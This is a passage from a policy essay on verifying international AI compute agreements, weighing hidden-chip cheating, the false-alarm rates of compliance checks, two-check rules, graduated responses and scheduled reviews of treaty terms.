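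These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example assumes that overtaking the leader briefly is enough to matter, though in the same simulation a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first. Gan, like Coe and Vaynman, assumes that every alarm is true, so the example may understate how fragile an agreement is.

The opposing view is that some cheating is tolerable if the honest states have far more computing power and can use it quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5%, about 300,000 chips by the earlier count, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. An accuser with half of the tracked chips could match that run in about three days using a tenth of its share. The violator's lead would then depend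 mostly on how long the accuser took to notice and respond.

This argument is persuasive for violations that involve using more computation. It is less persuasive if the secret project has found a better training method, which the accuser could not reproduce just by adding chips. A large reserve of chips would also let both sides start racing immediately if the agreement failed.

A violator's gain also depends on what the agreement forbids. The model agreement allows declared runs of any size, so a violator gains secrecy and perhaps a few months. Under a pause or a low ceiling on run size, it gains a capability that its rivals have promised not to build. The claim that AI agreements are unusually fragile is therefore strong for a pause between near equals and much weaker for an agreement about declaring runs. Daley adds that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little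 reason to accept monitoring.

### Remedies for lasting doubt

Requiring a second, independent check before any drastic action may bring the largest improvement for the least money. Suppose an alarm under the strict rule triggers a second check with the same error rates, and the agreement ends only if the accused fails both. Then d is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and f is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. This two-check rule deters gains of up to 80, as the strict rule does, and the agreement lasts 100 years on average, as it does under the lenient rule. But if half of the honest states that fail one check would also fail the other, because the same lawful data centre sets off both, f is 0.05 and the average life falls to 20 years.

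Graduated responses give the parties options between ignoring an alarm and ending the agreement. One failed check could lead to extra inspections, and a second to trade measures. The response to Russia's 9M729 missile had steps of this kind, but it lacked a test that Russia could have passed if it was innocent. An AI agreement should therefore specify which records or access would reverse each step. The parties could also agree on which hedges against cheating to allow, such as a declared reserve of idle chips. The United States called its own hedge, missile research, reversible, but it had chosen that hedge without Russia's agreement.

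If a panel cannot decide, it could publish a finding of "not determined" that triggers extra monitoring for a fixed period, perhaps a year. The accuser would get information it could use instead of hedging, and neither side could claim the panel had agreed with it. The monitoring should end automatically unless new evidence appears. To discourage a rival from making accusations just to get a year's access, the agreement could require the accuser to open a comparable site of its own. The finding would be least useful after an ending like the empty building in the worked dispute, because the monitors would have to track down 30,000 missing chips.

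The parties could also agree in advance on acceptable error rates, but could not measure f directly. If f were 1% a year, they would wait a century on average for one mistaken collapse. They would have to estimate f from tests of the separate methods, especially tests of whether those methods fail together. Joint technical trials could provide these tests. Daley wants short, repeated trials that measure what information each method leaks as well as what it detects, and would require tested evidence for any new demand for access.

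Even good trials would not keep a government in an agreement that no longer suits it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification cannot give states a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. The American complaint about China's missiles supports that view. Scheduled reviews of the limits and the membership would let a government that wants different terms ask for them openly, without having to cite a violation by the other side.
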